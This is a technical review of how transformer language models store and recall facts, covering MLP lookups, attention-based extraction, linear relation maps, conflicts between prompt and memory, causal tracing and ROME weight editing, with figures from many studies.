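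The team did find a neuron in layer 5 that looked like part of a lookup. It was more active on a random baseball player than on a random non-baseball athlete 89% of the time. Replacing its output with its average raised the model's prediction error on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. The neuron partly amplified a baseball signal already present in its input, but it still separated the players well (83%) when the team removed that signal. It also responded to "External" in the Wikipedia heading "External links".

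The pure hashing hypothesis failed. A random code contains no information about sports, so a probe should have done no better than chance (33%) until the lookup began. Instead, the probe was already about 50% accurate on the sum of the two name vectors, and its accuracy rose fairly smoothly, with a larger step between layers 4 and 5. The MLP layers also produced larger outputs for known names than for unknown ones, whereas pure hashing would treat them alike.

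A weaker version may still be right. The team compared the average MLP output for two athletes' names with the average after swapping their surnames. A linear layer would give identical averages. On a scale where 1 means the swapped names are no closer than arbitrary unknown names, the trained layers scored 0.6 to 0.7, and layers with shuffled weights scored 0.2 to 0.4. Training therefore seems to have made the layers better at separating names that share a word.

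The team found a flaw in one experiment that had seemed to offer further support. They removed from each athlete's state everything that could be built from the other athletes' states, and the baseball neuron's activation still distinguished players slightly better than chance (60%, against 50%). This suggested that the neuron used information specific to each person. But if every baseball player's state is a shared baseball direction plus noise, the other states don't capture that direction exactly, so some of it survives the removal and could explain the result.

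After six to seven person-months, Nanda and colleagues largely gave up on a neuron-level account. They argued that memorising has little structure to discover. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball does not help a model work out that George Brett played baseball, so training does not favour meaningful intermediate steps. They had no more success with small artificial networks that memorised arbitrary labels, even though they knew all the data. They recommended treating the early MLP layers as a table that turns a name into a vector of attributes (the step called enrichment), and studying how later parts of the model use that vector.

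Their failure is evidence that this lookup is hard to interpret, but not that interpreting it is impossible. They tested 1,500 facts, which is too few to determine what each of the about 50,000 neurons in the layers they studied does.

### Building an MLP that stores given facts

Another approach is to choose the facts and construct the weights. Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, count a fact as stored if the MLP's output g(x) for a subject with state x scores higher with the right answer's vector than with any other:

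g(x)·v(right answer) > g(x)·v(any other answer).

A counting argument gives a minimum size for such an MLP. With N subjects and M possible answers, there are Mᴺ possible sets of facts. A memory that can hold any one of these sets needs at least Mᴺ different settings, which requires N·log₂M bits. For 10,000 subjects and 1,024 answers, that is 100,000 bits. If each parameter holds 2 bits, the minimum is 50,000 parameters. By contrast, a memory with one neuron per fact and states of 1,600 numbers would need 3,200 weights per neuron, or 32 million weights.

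Dugan and colleagues come close to the minimum by compressing the answers:

1. They give each answer a short code, using a random matrix to shrink the best output vector for that answer.
2. They build neurons that turn each subject's state into the code of its answer. They set the gating weights at random and find the other input weights by solving a system of linear equations.
3. They multiply the code by the same random matrix to expand it into a full-length output.

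The right answer only has to score highest, so the output doesn't have to match the original vector exactly. The code's length therefore only has to grow with the logarithm of M. The neurons need about two parameters for every number in each subject's code, so the total number of parameters grows with N·log M.

The necessary length of the code also depends on the geometry of the answers. If the vectors for two answers are (1, 0) and (2, 0), an output of (1, 0) scores 1 with the first and 2 with the second, so the MLP gives the second answer even though its output matches the first. To give the first answer, it has to output something like (−1, 0), which scores −1 and −2. Dugan and colleagues use a number ρ to measure how easy the answers are to separate, and ρ explained over 97% of the variation in the size of MLP needed, for trained as well as constructed MLPs. In the table, d is the length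 of the state, and the third row is a construction by Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024).

| MLP | Number of parameters grows with |
|---|---|
| Theoretical minimum | N·log M |
| One neuron per fact | N·d |
| Nichani and colleagues | N·(log M)¹² |
| Dugan and colleagues | N·(log M)/ρ² |

In experiments, the new construction needed 5 to 150 times fewer parameters than the one by Nichani and colleagues. MLPs trained in the ordinary way needed about 20 times fewer than the new construction, although the size of both grew at the same rate with the number of facts. When Dugan and colleagues kept the design but trained its two parts, the gap shrank to a factor of about 4.

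A memory is useful to a transformer only if the rest of the model can query it. Dugan and colleagues put a constructed MLP into a one-layer transformer, froze it, and trained the other weights to find a key token among meaningless ones and output the matching answer. When they swapped in an MLP that stored different facts, the transformer gave the new answers with over 99% accuracy, so it had learned to use the MLP instead of memorising the facts elsewhere. Swapping worked equally well on artificial sentences about books and authors, where it raised the prediction error on other words by at most about 3%.

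To do this, Dugan and colleagues had to remove the transformer's residual stream, so that each layer's input was no longer added to its output. They also had to fix the attention layer to copy states unchanged. MLPs that stored more facts were harder for the transformer to use, apparently because small changes in their input caused large changes in their output.

### Facts in the weights or in the embeddings

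Theories of associative memory describe storage more generally. A matrix W can store pairs of keys and values as the sum v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …, and multiplying it by k₁ gives

Wk₁ = (k₁·k₁)v₁ + (k₂·k₁)v₂ + …

The first term is the right answer and the others are interference. As in superposition, random keys interfere only slightly, so a d-by-d matrix can hold roughly d² facts, compared with d if the keys had to be at right angles. In *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026) studied whether training can find such a solution by analysing three steps of gradient descent in a one-layer transformer that has to pick one informative token out of a sequence. For short sequences, training could reach nearly optimal storage with nearly the minimum number of examples. For long ones, it needed either more parameters or more examples, because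 packing facts more tightly makes them harder to learn.

These theories assume random embeddings that contain no facts. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, let the model learn its embeddings and found that the facts are instead in the subject's vector, and the MLP only selects among them. Suppose the vector for Jordan is (1, 0, 0, 1), where the first two numbers are a code for basketball and the last two a code for Chicago. For a question about sport, the MLP also receives a signal g, which is 1 for the first pair and 0 for the second. Its neurons, which are the same for every athlete, compute max(0, c + g − 1) for each number c. The output is (1, 0, 0, 0), which keeps the code for basketball and removes the one for Chicago.

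Ravfogel and colleagues prove that for N subjects and R relations, the embedding's length and the MLP's width need to grow only with R·log N. Storing the facts still takes a similar total number of parameters, but most of them are in the embedding table because every subject has its own embedding.

They then trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. With learned embeddings, 128 dimensions were enough for 16 relations, compared with 512 when the embeddings stayed random. A linear map could recover the answers from the learned embeddings almost perfectly. They also froze the MLP, replaced all the facts, and calculated new embeddings to encode the new answers. The MLP retrieved many of them without retraining, which a lookup table for the old facts could not have done.

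The theory also predicts which mistakes a model makes when its embeddings are too small. In models with 24 to 48 dimensions, 78% to 84% of errors gave a correct fact about the subject but for the wrong relation, compared with 0.37% expected by chance. With random embeddings, 39% of errors were of this kind, compared with 84% for learned embeddings at a similar accuracy.

In five pretrained models, including Llama 3.1 8B, Ravfogel and colleagues found that a linear map could often predict the answer's output direction from the state at the subject's last token. On a set of Wikipedia facts that the models knew, the map ranked the right token first 53% to 55% of the time in the best layer, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. This is a correlation, and it was weaker in the initial embeddings than in later layers. No single embedding represents a person with a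 name like Michael Jordan, so the model has to assemble the vector of attributes first. The lookup that Nanda and colleagues studied does this, and a selector could then operate on the result.

### What a construction shows about a trained model

A construction proves that a certain storage scheme can work, which answers the objection that an MLP layer has too few neurons to hold so many facts. The limit of N·log₂M bits also applies to trained models, but it doesn't determine where a model keeps those bits. According to research that Dugan and colleagues cite, trained models store facts at close to the best possible rate, which is consistent with storage in either MLP weights or embeddings.

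The swapping experiments distinguish the two better. In the transformers of Dugan and colleagues, the facts changed with the MLP, whereas in those of Ravfogel and colleagues, they changed with the embeddings while the MLP stayed the same. Each result is convincing for its own one-layer model, but they can't both fully describe recall in Pythia, where several layers contribute. Researchers can't simply swap out Pythia's MLP layers 2 to 6, because those layers also process everything else in the text. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that errors might reveal how pretrained models store facts, but they leave that test to future work.

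Trained MLPs also stored facts with about a twentieth of the parameters that Dugan and colleagues' construction needed. They may use a more compact version of the same scheme or a different scheme, and we can't tell which from equal growth rates.

The construction is more informative about the search for readable neurons. Its gating weights are random, and its other input weights come from solving equations for all the facts together, so there is no reason to expect any single neuron to represent an athlete or a sport. Yet the layer recalls every fact. A trained layer could likewise work well as a memory without containing any knowledge neurons.

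## How recall proceeds: enrichment, propagation and extraction

MLP layers can add "basketball" to the residual stream at "Jordan", but the model gives its answer four tokens later, at "of". By then the state at "Jordan" may also contain Chicago, the NBA and many other attributes. The model has to move the right attribute to the final token and either leave the others behind or outweigh them.

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, traced this process in GPT-2 XL and in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. They used about 1,200 CounterFact prompts per model, all of which the model completed correctly, and described three steps:

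1. Enrichment: early MLP layers add many of the subject's attributes to the state at its last token.
2. Propagation: information about the relation moves to the final token.
3. Extraction: attention heads at the final token draw the requested attribute from the subject's state.

### Evidence for the three steps

Geva and colleagues used attention knockout to find out when information reaches the final token. They cut the final token's attention to chosen positions in nine neighbouring layers of GPT-2 XL or five of GPT-J. Cutting attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the answer by up to 60%. Cutting attention to the other tokens, which express the relation, lowered it by 35% to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation reached the final token before information about the subject, whichever appeared first in the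 prompt.

The "attributes rate" measures enrichment. The logit lens decodes the state at the subject's last token, and the rate is the share of the top 50 tokens that occur in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. The rate rose through the layers to nearly 50%. The average of the subject's token embeddings scored only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of the attributes must come from later computation.

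The rate counts words related to the subject, even if they don't reflect correct facts about it. For the quarterback Joe Montana, GPT-J's top tokens included "NFL" and "quarterback". For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, GPT-2 XL's top tokens included "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

Zeroing the outputs of ten consecutive early MLP layers at the subject's last token reduced the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL by about 88%, while doing the same to attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. Zeroing ten layers is a drastic intervention, and some of the 88% may reflect general damage to the state. But the equally drastic intervention on attention had a much smaller effect, which is good evidence that the MLP layers do most of the enrichment.

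For the third step, the researchers decoded what each layer added at the final token and counted an extraction whenever the top decoded token matched the model's eventual answer. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention layer extracted the answer for 68.2% of prompts, and at least one MLP layer did so for 31.3%. The figure for attention fell to 30.2% when the final token couldn't attend to the subject, and to 31.5% when it couldn't attend to the relation.

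The attention layers did more than pass on the subject's most prominent attribute. The right answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the subject's decoded state, but first in the output of the extracting layer. Extraction also depended on enrichment, since the extraction rate fell by up to half when Geva and colleagues gave later attention layers the subject's state from an early layer.

Some of the knowledge may be stored in the attention heads. For 30.2% of extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, at least one head's OV circuit mapped the embedding of a subject token to outputs whose top ten included the answer. In GPT-2 XL, these mappings were spread over 150 heads, mostly in the upper half of the model. The test is approximate because in a real run the heads read enriched states rather than raw embeddings.

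### Adding up incomplete answers

In *Summing Up The Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023) examined single heads in Pythia-2.8b and found many much less selective than "extracting the requested attribute" suggests. They split each head's direct contribution to the right answer by source position, then averaged the results over prompts with the same relation. A subject head gets more than ten times as much of its contribution from the subject's tokens as from the relation's. For a relation head the ratio is reversed, and a mixed head lies in between.

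Subject heads raise the logits of the subject's attributes, regardless of the question. One head raises the logit of "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the question is which country he is from. Relation heads raise the logits of many possible answers to the question, such as a range of sports, largely regardless of the subject. MLP layers at the final token do much the same as relation heads.

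Suppose the subject heads add 2 each to "basketball" and "Chicago", and the relation heads add 1.5 each to "basketball" and "football".

| Source | Basketball | Chicago | Football |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject heads | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Relation heads | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| Sum | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

Each group leaves two candidates tied, but the sum favours "basketball". If these were the only three candidates, their probabilities would be 74%, 16% and 10%. An MLP layer that added 1 to both sports would raise "basketball" to 82%, even though it doesn't distinguish basketball from football. If the prompt asked for the city of Jordan's team, the relation heads might instead add 1.5 to "Chicago" and "Boston". "Chicago" would then score highest, at 3.5, without any change in the subject heads.

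Chughtai and colleagues call a computation additive if several components each independently raise the right answer's score, their outputs differ in kind, and the sum favours the right answer even when individual components do not. They illustrate this with a test for divisibility by 6. One circuit adds 1 to the score for "yes" if a number is even, another adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and a constant subtracts 1.5. The total is positive only when both conditions hold (0.5 for 12, but −0.5 for 9), so neither circuit has to test for divisibility by 6 itself.

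Chughtai and colleagues speculate that models use this method because it takes fewer steps than first selecting an attribute and then retrieving it, and because small contributions to wrong answers do little harm after the softmax. Doubling every number in the table would raise the probability of "basketball" from 74% to 94%, even though the contributions to "Chicago" and "football" would double too.

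A single logit difference would miss half of this computation, because comparing "basketball" with "football" hides the relation heads and comparing it with "Chicago" hides the subject heads.

Mixed heads attend to both the subject and the relation. Their output from the relation's tokens often favours the right answer too, probably because earlier layers have already copied information about the subject there. Splitting a head's output by token position can therefore misattribute it, since the head may get information about Jordan from the token "plays".

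Chughtai and colleagues' evidence comes mainly from direct contributions on a small, handwritten set of prompts. They counted an answer as known if it was among the model's top ten tokens. They also tested the relation heads causally by patching the most important ones with their outputs for other subjects. This did not lower performance on average, which supports the claim that these heads ignore the subject. They found similar mechanisms in other models, including GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, but preliminary results suggested that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models.

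### Do the two accounts conflict?

In both accounts, MLP layers enrich the subject's representation and attention heads carry its attributes to the end of the prompt. They differ on what the relation does. Geva and colleagues describe it as a query that determines what the heads extract, whereas in the additive account it mostly contributes its own list of candidate answers.

Geva and colleagues' extraction measure can't distinguish between these, because it decodes the output of a whole attention layer. If the subject heads and relation heads in the table were in the same layer, that layer's top token would be "basketball", and the measure would count this as an extraction even though no head had selected the sport. Their knockout results are also ambiguous, because cutting attention to "plays the sport of" would lower the answer's probability whether it removed a query or 1.5 points of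 direct support.

When the final token could not attend to the subject, an attention layer still ranked the right answer first for 30.2% of prompts. This looks odd on the other account, but the additive account may explain it, because relation heads that raise the scores of common answers would sometimes be right by chance. Information about the subject could also have reached the final token through the relation's tokens.

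But heads can also be selective through their attention patterns. Suppose a subject head puts 0.8 of its attention on "Jordan" when the prompt asks for a sport and 0.2 when it asks for a birthplace. Its OV circuit copies the same attributes in both cases, but the head's contribution to "basketball" falls from 2 to 0.5. Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that the relation sometimes affects subject heads in this way.

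More recent evidence suggests that this effect matters. *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall* (2026) studied facts that change over time, using prompts that specify a year. At every layer of all four models tested, changing the relation had a larger effect than changing the year on which heads attended to the subject. The paper then ablated what the most relation-sensitive heads had read from the subject, and found that these heads causally supported the right answer.

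Both designs are possible in theory. Ravfogel and colleagues show that attention can select the attribute without an MLP, using one head per relation that attends to the subject only when that relation is requested. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a one-layer model in which a subject head and a relation head jointly determine the answer. The two accounts therefore conflict only in their strict forms, in which the relation either does all the selecting or never affects what the heads read. In a trained model, the relation can both direct attention and add its own candidate answers, and the balance may differ between relations.

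### Relations as linear maps

If heads do most of the extraction, the step from the subject's state to the answer might be nearly linear, since a head with a fixed attention pattern is a linear function of what it reads. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, tested this by approximating each relation with

final state ≈ βWs + b,

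where s is the state at the subject's last token in a middle layer. W is the Jacobian (matrix of slopes) from s to the final state, averaged over eight examples. The vector b is the same for every subject, and β is a constant that corrects for slopes that are too shallow. The researchers then applied the map to new subjects and checked how often its top token matched the model's.

The tests covered 47 relations, mainly in GPT-J, and used only examples that the model answered correctly. For 48% of the relations, the linear map reproduced the model's answer for most subjects. The worst result was for company chief executives, where GPT-J gave the correct name for 69 companies but no linear method matched its answers more than 6% of the time.

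Relations whose answers are names of people or companies failed most often. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that such relations may have too many possible answers for a model to encode linearly in one layer, so it may need several layers. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the range of possible answers predicted how strongly a relation's features were concentrated in single heads.

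Applying the map to the subject's initial embedding worked poorly, which supports the enrichment step. For one relation in GPT-J, the map worked well from layer 7 to layer 17 and then failed abruptly. The later layers may replace the subject's attributes with information for predicting the next word. When the prompt left out the relation's words, so that the answer came directly after the name, the map kept improving in later layers.

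To test whether the model uses these linear directions, the researchers inverted the map. If the map takes the model's state for Miles Davis to "trumpet", its inverse gives the change to that state that should make the model answer "guitar". Such edits often changed the answer as intended. For selected relations, they worked about as well as replacing the entire state with that of a guitarist. The edits usually succeeded more often than the map correctly predicted the model's answers, so a map can be good enough to steer a model without fully describing what the model does.

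The formula also fits the additive account. In the Jordan example, the subject term would supply 2 for "basketball" and 2 for "Chicago", while b would supply 1.5 for each sport. If subject heads ignored the relation, W would be the same for every relation and only b would change. Hernandez and colleagues estimated a separate W for each relation, so their maps' success is also compatible with selective heads.

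### When the prompt contradicts memory

A linear map can also reveal a fact that the model doesn't output. Hernandez and colleagues gave GPT-J prompts that stated a falsehood twice, such as that England's capital is Oslo, and then asked for the capital. The model ranked the true answer first only 2% of the time. When they applied the relation's linear map to the hidden state at the last mention of the subject, the true answer ranked first 54% of the time and in the top three 71% of the time. So the false statement changed the output without erasing the stored fact, at least in many cases.

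In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) investigated how a false answer in the prompt overrides the true one. They gave GPT-2 small 10,000 prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". The model ranked the prompt's answer above the true one 96% of the time. Attention layers contributed more to this ranking than MLP layers did, and nearly all the difference arose after the first five layers.

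Two heads in the last two layers strongly favoured the true answer by attending to "Google" and lowering its logit. If "Google" has a logit of 15 and "Apple" one of 13, subtracting 3 from "Google" leaves "Apple" with the higher logit, even though recall of the fact is no stronger. Earlier research had found that the same two heads suppress copying in general. They would presumably also lower a true answer that appeared in the prompt, so it would be misleading to call them truth heads.

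Ortu and colleagues multiplied these two heads' attention to the false answer by five, which raised the share of true answers from 4% to 50%. In Pythia-6.9B, the same change to three heads raised it from 30% to 50%. Ablating the two heads in GPT-2 small lowered the share of true answers from 4.13% to 0.65%.

Yu and colleagues could make Pythia-1.4b follow the prompt by reversing one head, but amplifying that head raised the share of memorised capitals only from 43% to 50%. The head's output weights mainly promoted geographical words, and the intervention did not carry over to CounterFact, where it made both the memorised answer and the one in the prompt less common. Ortu and colleagues suggest that the studies got different results because they differed in their prompts, their range of topics and how precisely they changed the attention.

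The strength of the memory also affects which answer a model gives. Yu and colleagues built 62,992 prompts by pairing every country with every wrong capital. Models gave the true capital more often when the country was common in the training data. They were also less likely to repeat a false capital if that city was common, so they repeated "Beijing" less often than "Palikir". Larger models relied more on memory. Ortu and colleagues found that models also gave the true answer more often when the true and false answers had similar meanings.

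Heads may not have fixed roles when memory and prompt conflict. According to *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), Li and colleagues found in 2025 that heads favouring memory and heads favouring the prompt can switch roles when the degree of conflict changes slightly. The effects of several interventions also did not simply add up. A head that changes the answer on one set of prompts is therefore a poor general control for whether a model relies on its memory.

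A passage in the prompt can override a model's memory without contradicting it. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites an experiment on six models in which adding a passage, even an irrelevant one, made them disregard the answer they had learned in over 60% of cases. Larger and newer models still struggle with real conflicts. In *Task Matters* (2025), on tasks that required relying on a given passage, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored about 31 points lower when the passage implausibly contradicted what it had learned than when there was no conflict. Images can also conflict with memory. In the models that *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) examined, a small group of upper-layer heads determined whether the output followed the picture or the memory, with attention favouring the picture and MLP layers the memory.

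### Differences between model families

Most of this evidence comes from GPT-2, GPT-J and Pythia. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 CounterFact prompts that each model answered correctly. They first added noise to the subject's embeddings and restored one component's output at a time. At the subject's last token, early MLP layers had the largest effects in GPT-2 XL and LLaMA-3.2-1B, but early attention layers stood out in Qwen-2.5-1.5B and in a DeepSeek model based on it.

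In a second test, which gave a different result, the researchers restored a state but kept the attention or MLP output corrupted in the layer where that component's effects were most concentrated. They then measured how much of the restoration's benefit disappeared.

| Model | Loss with attention corrupted | Loss with MLP corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31% | 70% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 11% | 89% |
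| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8% | 84% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0% | 84% |

By this measure, MLP layers were much more important in all four models. Choe and colleagues argue that the test underestimates attention because information can flow around a single corrupted attention layer. In a third test, they zeroed five consecutive attention or MLP layers and counted how many of the top 50 tokens at the subject still resembled its attributes. Removing early attention layers reduced this count substantially in the Qwen-based models, and they conclude that early attention contributes more to recall in those models than MLP layers do.

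The results are good evidence that the families differ, but weaker evidence that Qwen's attention layers store the facts. Restoring an early attention output puts back clean information about who the subject is, which later MLP layers might use to look up the attributes. This would explain why the benefit vanished when the MLP output stayed corrupted. Zeroing early attention could likewise prevent the model from combining the tokens of a name. But Choe and colleagues repeated the first test with one-token subjects and found the same pattern, so combining tokens can't be the whole explanation.

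The model families don't divide cleanly either. Early attention also mattered in GPT-2 Large and, in the third test, in LLaMA-3.2-3B. One of the larger Qwen-based DeepSeek models gave inconsistent results. DeepSeek's models mostly resembled the Qwen or LLaMA models they were built from, which suggests the pattern forms before DeepSeek's additional training. Choe and colleagues compared MLP size, number of heads, type of attention, tokenizer and vocabulary size, but none consistently predicted which pattern a model showed.

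A smaller study, *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models* (Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues, 2025), also found evidence that early attention matters in Qwen. It compared 30 recall questions with 30 reasoning questions in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The heads more strongly associated with recall were mostly in the early layers and attended narrowly to names. Disabling the recall components lowered recall accuracy by about 15% but hardly affected reasoning. The study used few prompts and included no comparable analysis of another model family, so it does not show that Qwen is unusual.

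### How recall changes during training

Even within one model, the components involved in recall change during training. In *Time Course MechInterp*, Hakimi, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) examined 40 snapshots of OLMo-7B, whose developers released its intermediate versions. For 160 facts, they traced each prediction backwards through the model and kept only the connections whose contributions exceeded a threshold. They classified each attention head as active throughout the sentence, at the subject and answer, only for answers to one relation, or only for the answer to one fact.

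The number of active heads rose from 113 to 423 out of 1,024. Of the initial 113, 94 were general heads, so early predictions relied mostly on broadly useful heads. More specialised heads joined later, and the final set included 233 general heads, 78 specific to a relation's answers and 99 specific to single answers.

General heads were also the most stable, with 95% keeping their role from one snapshot to the next. Only 48% of the answer-specific heads kept theirs, and 29% became inactive. The answer-specific heads in the last intermediate snapshot had an overlap of 0.2 with those in the final model (1 would mean identical sets). But more than two thirds of the training took place between the two, from 838 billion tokens to 2.7 trillion.

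Some of the turnover may also come from how heads are classified. A head counts as having a role if it is active in more than 10% of the relevant cases, so a change from 9% to 11% gives it a new role even if it works almost as before. Hakimi and colleagues report that other reasonable thresholds gave the same overall trends. The MLP layers looked steadier, and most kept a general role, but each layer contains thousands of neurons, and treating it as one component would hide changes among them.

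The model reached 80% accuracy on a group of mostly place-related facts after training on about 100 billion tokens, but needed about 290 billion for the names of authors, film directors and chief executives. By that stage, the right name was usually among the model's top ten candidates even when it didn't come first. Hakimi and colleagues say the names took longer because the training data contains many more prominent people than prominent places, which gives the model more plausible names to choose between.

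## Whether a fact has a location

If a model's weights link Michael Jordan to basketball, it seems natural to ask which weights do so. The usual argument that a fact has a particular location runs as follows:

1. Restoring one hidden state in a damaged run brings back the right answer.
2. So that state carries the fact.
3. So the layers that produced the state store the fact.
4. So editing those layers is the best way to change the fact.

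Each inference could fail even if the statement before it is true. The argument rests mostly on two methods that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022. Causal tracing looks for the important states, and rank-one model editing (ROME) edits one layer's weights to change a fact.

### Causal tracing

Causal tracing is a kind of activation patching that corrupts the prompt with noise. Meng and colleagues took 1,000 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly and ran each in three ways:

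- In the clean run, the model gave the right answer an average probability of 27%.
- In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens, with a spread three times that of the embeddings themselves. The probability fell to about 8%, a total effect of 18.6 percentage points.
- In the restored run, they kept the noise but overwrote one state with its value from the clean run. They then measured how far the probability rose.

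As expected, states at the final token in the last layers had large effects. More surprisingly, states at the subject's last token in the middle layers were also important. Restoring just one of these, at layer 15, recovered 8.7 points on average, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

To find out which components were responsible, the researchers restored MLP and attention outputs separately. Restoring one layer's output had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the subject's last token, MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention outputs only 1.6. The 6.6 points are therefore the effect of restoring MLP outputs in a fifth of the model's layers.

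The averages also hide exceptions. When the model named the maker of Windows Media Player, the important states were at "Windows", not "Player". For the headquarters of Mitsubishi Electric, they were at "Mitsubishi".

Meng and colleagues concluded that the middle MLP layers carry out the enrichment step. They also conjectured that any of these layers could store any fact equally well. So even under the original hypothesis, facts were located in a region of the model rather than each in its own layer.

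### Rank-one editing

If a middle MLP layer works as a memory, it should be possible to write a new fact into it. ROME treats the layer's output weights as a matrix W that turns a key k (the activations of the layer's neurons) into a value v (the vector the layer adds to the stream). To move the Space Needle from Seattle to Paris, it takes three steps:

1. Run the model on short random texts that end in "Space Needle", and average the neurons' activations at the last token. This gives the key k*.
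2. Search by gradient descent for a layer output v* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that it turns k* into v* while disturbing other keys as little as possible.

The last step has an exact solution:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ, where Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The matrix C is the sum of kkᵀ over a sample of Wikipedia text, so it records which activations are usually large. Multiplying W′ by k* gives Wk* + (v* − Wk*), which is v*. The added matrix has rank one because it is one column times one row.

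For example, suppose W leaves every key unchanged, k* is (1, 1) and we want v* to be (1, 3). Suppose C has 4 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, because the first neuron is usually more active. Then C⁻¹k* is (0.25, 1) and Λ is (0, 1.6). The new matrix turns (1, 1) into (1, 3), as intended, but it also turns (1, 0) into (1, 0.4), an error of 0.4. Without C, that error would be 1, but the error on the less common key (0, 1) would fall from 1.6 to 1.

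Meng and colleagues compared ROME with other methods on 7,500 CounterFact records in GPT-2 XL. The table shows, as percentages, how often the new answer became more probable than the old one, on the edited prompt and on paraphrases, and how often the true answer stayed more probable than the new one for neighbouring subjects.

| Method | Edited prompt | Paraphrases | Neighbours unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
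| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| Fine-tuning with a limit on weight changes | 99.1 | 48.7 | 70.3 |
| Editing knowledge neurons | 28.7 | 28.0 | 72.9 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

ROME was the only method the researchers tested whose edits carried over to paraphrases and mostly left facts about similar subjects unchanged. Edits worked best at the subject's last token and generalised best at layer 18, close to the region found by causal tracing. The researchers took this as confirmation that the region stores facts. However, ROME changes a fact in one direction only. Editing the Space Needle's location doesn't change the model's answer about Seattle's best-known landmark, which needs a separate edit.

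### Four senses of "located"

Researchers who say that a fact is located at some layer may mean that the fact can be read from that layer, that the layer is necessary for recalling it, that the layer is sufficient for recalling it, or that the fact can be edited there. The layer can be different for each meaning, even in a very simple model.

Suppose a model has six layers. At "Jordan", layer 1 combines the two names. Layers 2 and 3 each detect the full name and add 1 to "basketball", and either addition alone is enough for the right answer. Layer 4 adds nothing. A head at the start of layer 5 copies the sport to "of", so whatever layers 5 and 6 do at "Jordan" comes too late to affect the answer.

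| Sense | Test | Layers that pass |
|---|---|---|
| Readable | A probe can recover the sport from the state after the layer | 2 to 6 |
| Needed | Removing the layer's output at "Jordan" changes the answer | 1 |
| Sufficient | Restoring the layer's output in a corrupted run brings back the answer | 1 to 3 |
| Editable | Some change to the layer's MLP weights makes the model answer "baseball" | 1 to 4 |

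Layers 2 and 3 store the fact, but no test identifies exactly those two. Layer 1 passes the test of whether a layer is needed, because the other layers can't find the sport without the full name. Layer 4 can be edited to change the answer, because new weights there could add 3 to "baseball", outweighing the 2 that the model has already added to "basketball".

The two tests can also disagree in real models. In the Qwen-based models that Choe and colleagues traced, restoring early attention outputs brought back much of the answer, but keeping those outputs corrupted had little effect.

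### What a restored state carries

The average result of causal tracing has held up well. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same early-to-middle MLP site at the subject's last token in Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and two diffusion models, which fill in masked words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The effect was weaker and more spread out in the diffusion models.

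Traces of single facts are much less stable. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's connection to Paris to layer 16 with the wording "is in the middle of", but to layer 12 with "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and layer 20 with a third wording. If a trace showed where a fact is stored, rewording the prompt shouldn't change the layer. Further training can also move the average peak, which shifted from layer 8 to layer 14 in Qwen3 after the model had learned to follow instructions (*Moir*, 2026). Zhang and Nanda found that the peak in GPT-2 XL largely disappears when a matched subject replaces the noise.

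Even a reliable trace doesn't prove that a state carries the fact, since the state may only identify the subject for later layers. Meng and colleagues tested for this by restoring a state while keeping that token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect, so they had probably supplied only the subject's identity. States in higher layers kept most of their effect, which is good evidence that they already contain what the MLP layers retrieved, at least on average.

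### Which layers compute a fact

The next inference, about which layers produced the state, is harder to test because every layer below the state could have contributed. Hochman and colleagues searched for the smallest sufficient set of layers, using 2,000 CounterFact prompts each in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. One of their examples is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German".

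The first operation, *lock*, takes the state at the subject's tokens after a given layer and feeds it unchanged to every later layer at those tokens, while the model processes the rest of the prompt as usual. The earliest layer at which the state can be locked with the model still answering "German" is where the model has processed the name enough to give that answer. On average, this was layer 4.61 in Llama and layer 7.97 in Qwen, although some facts took until layer 15 or even 20.

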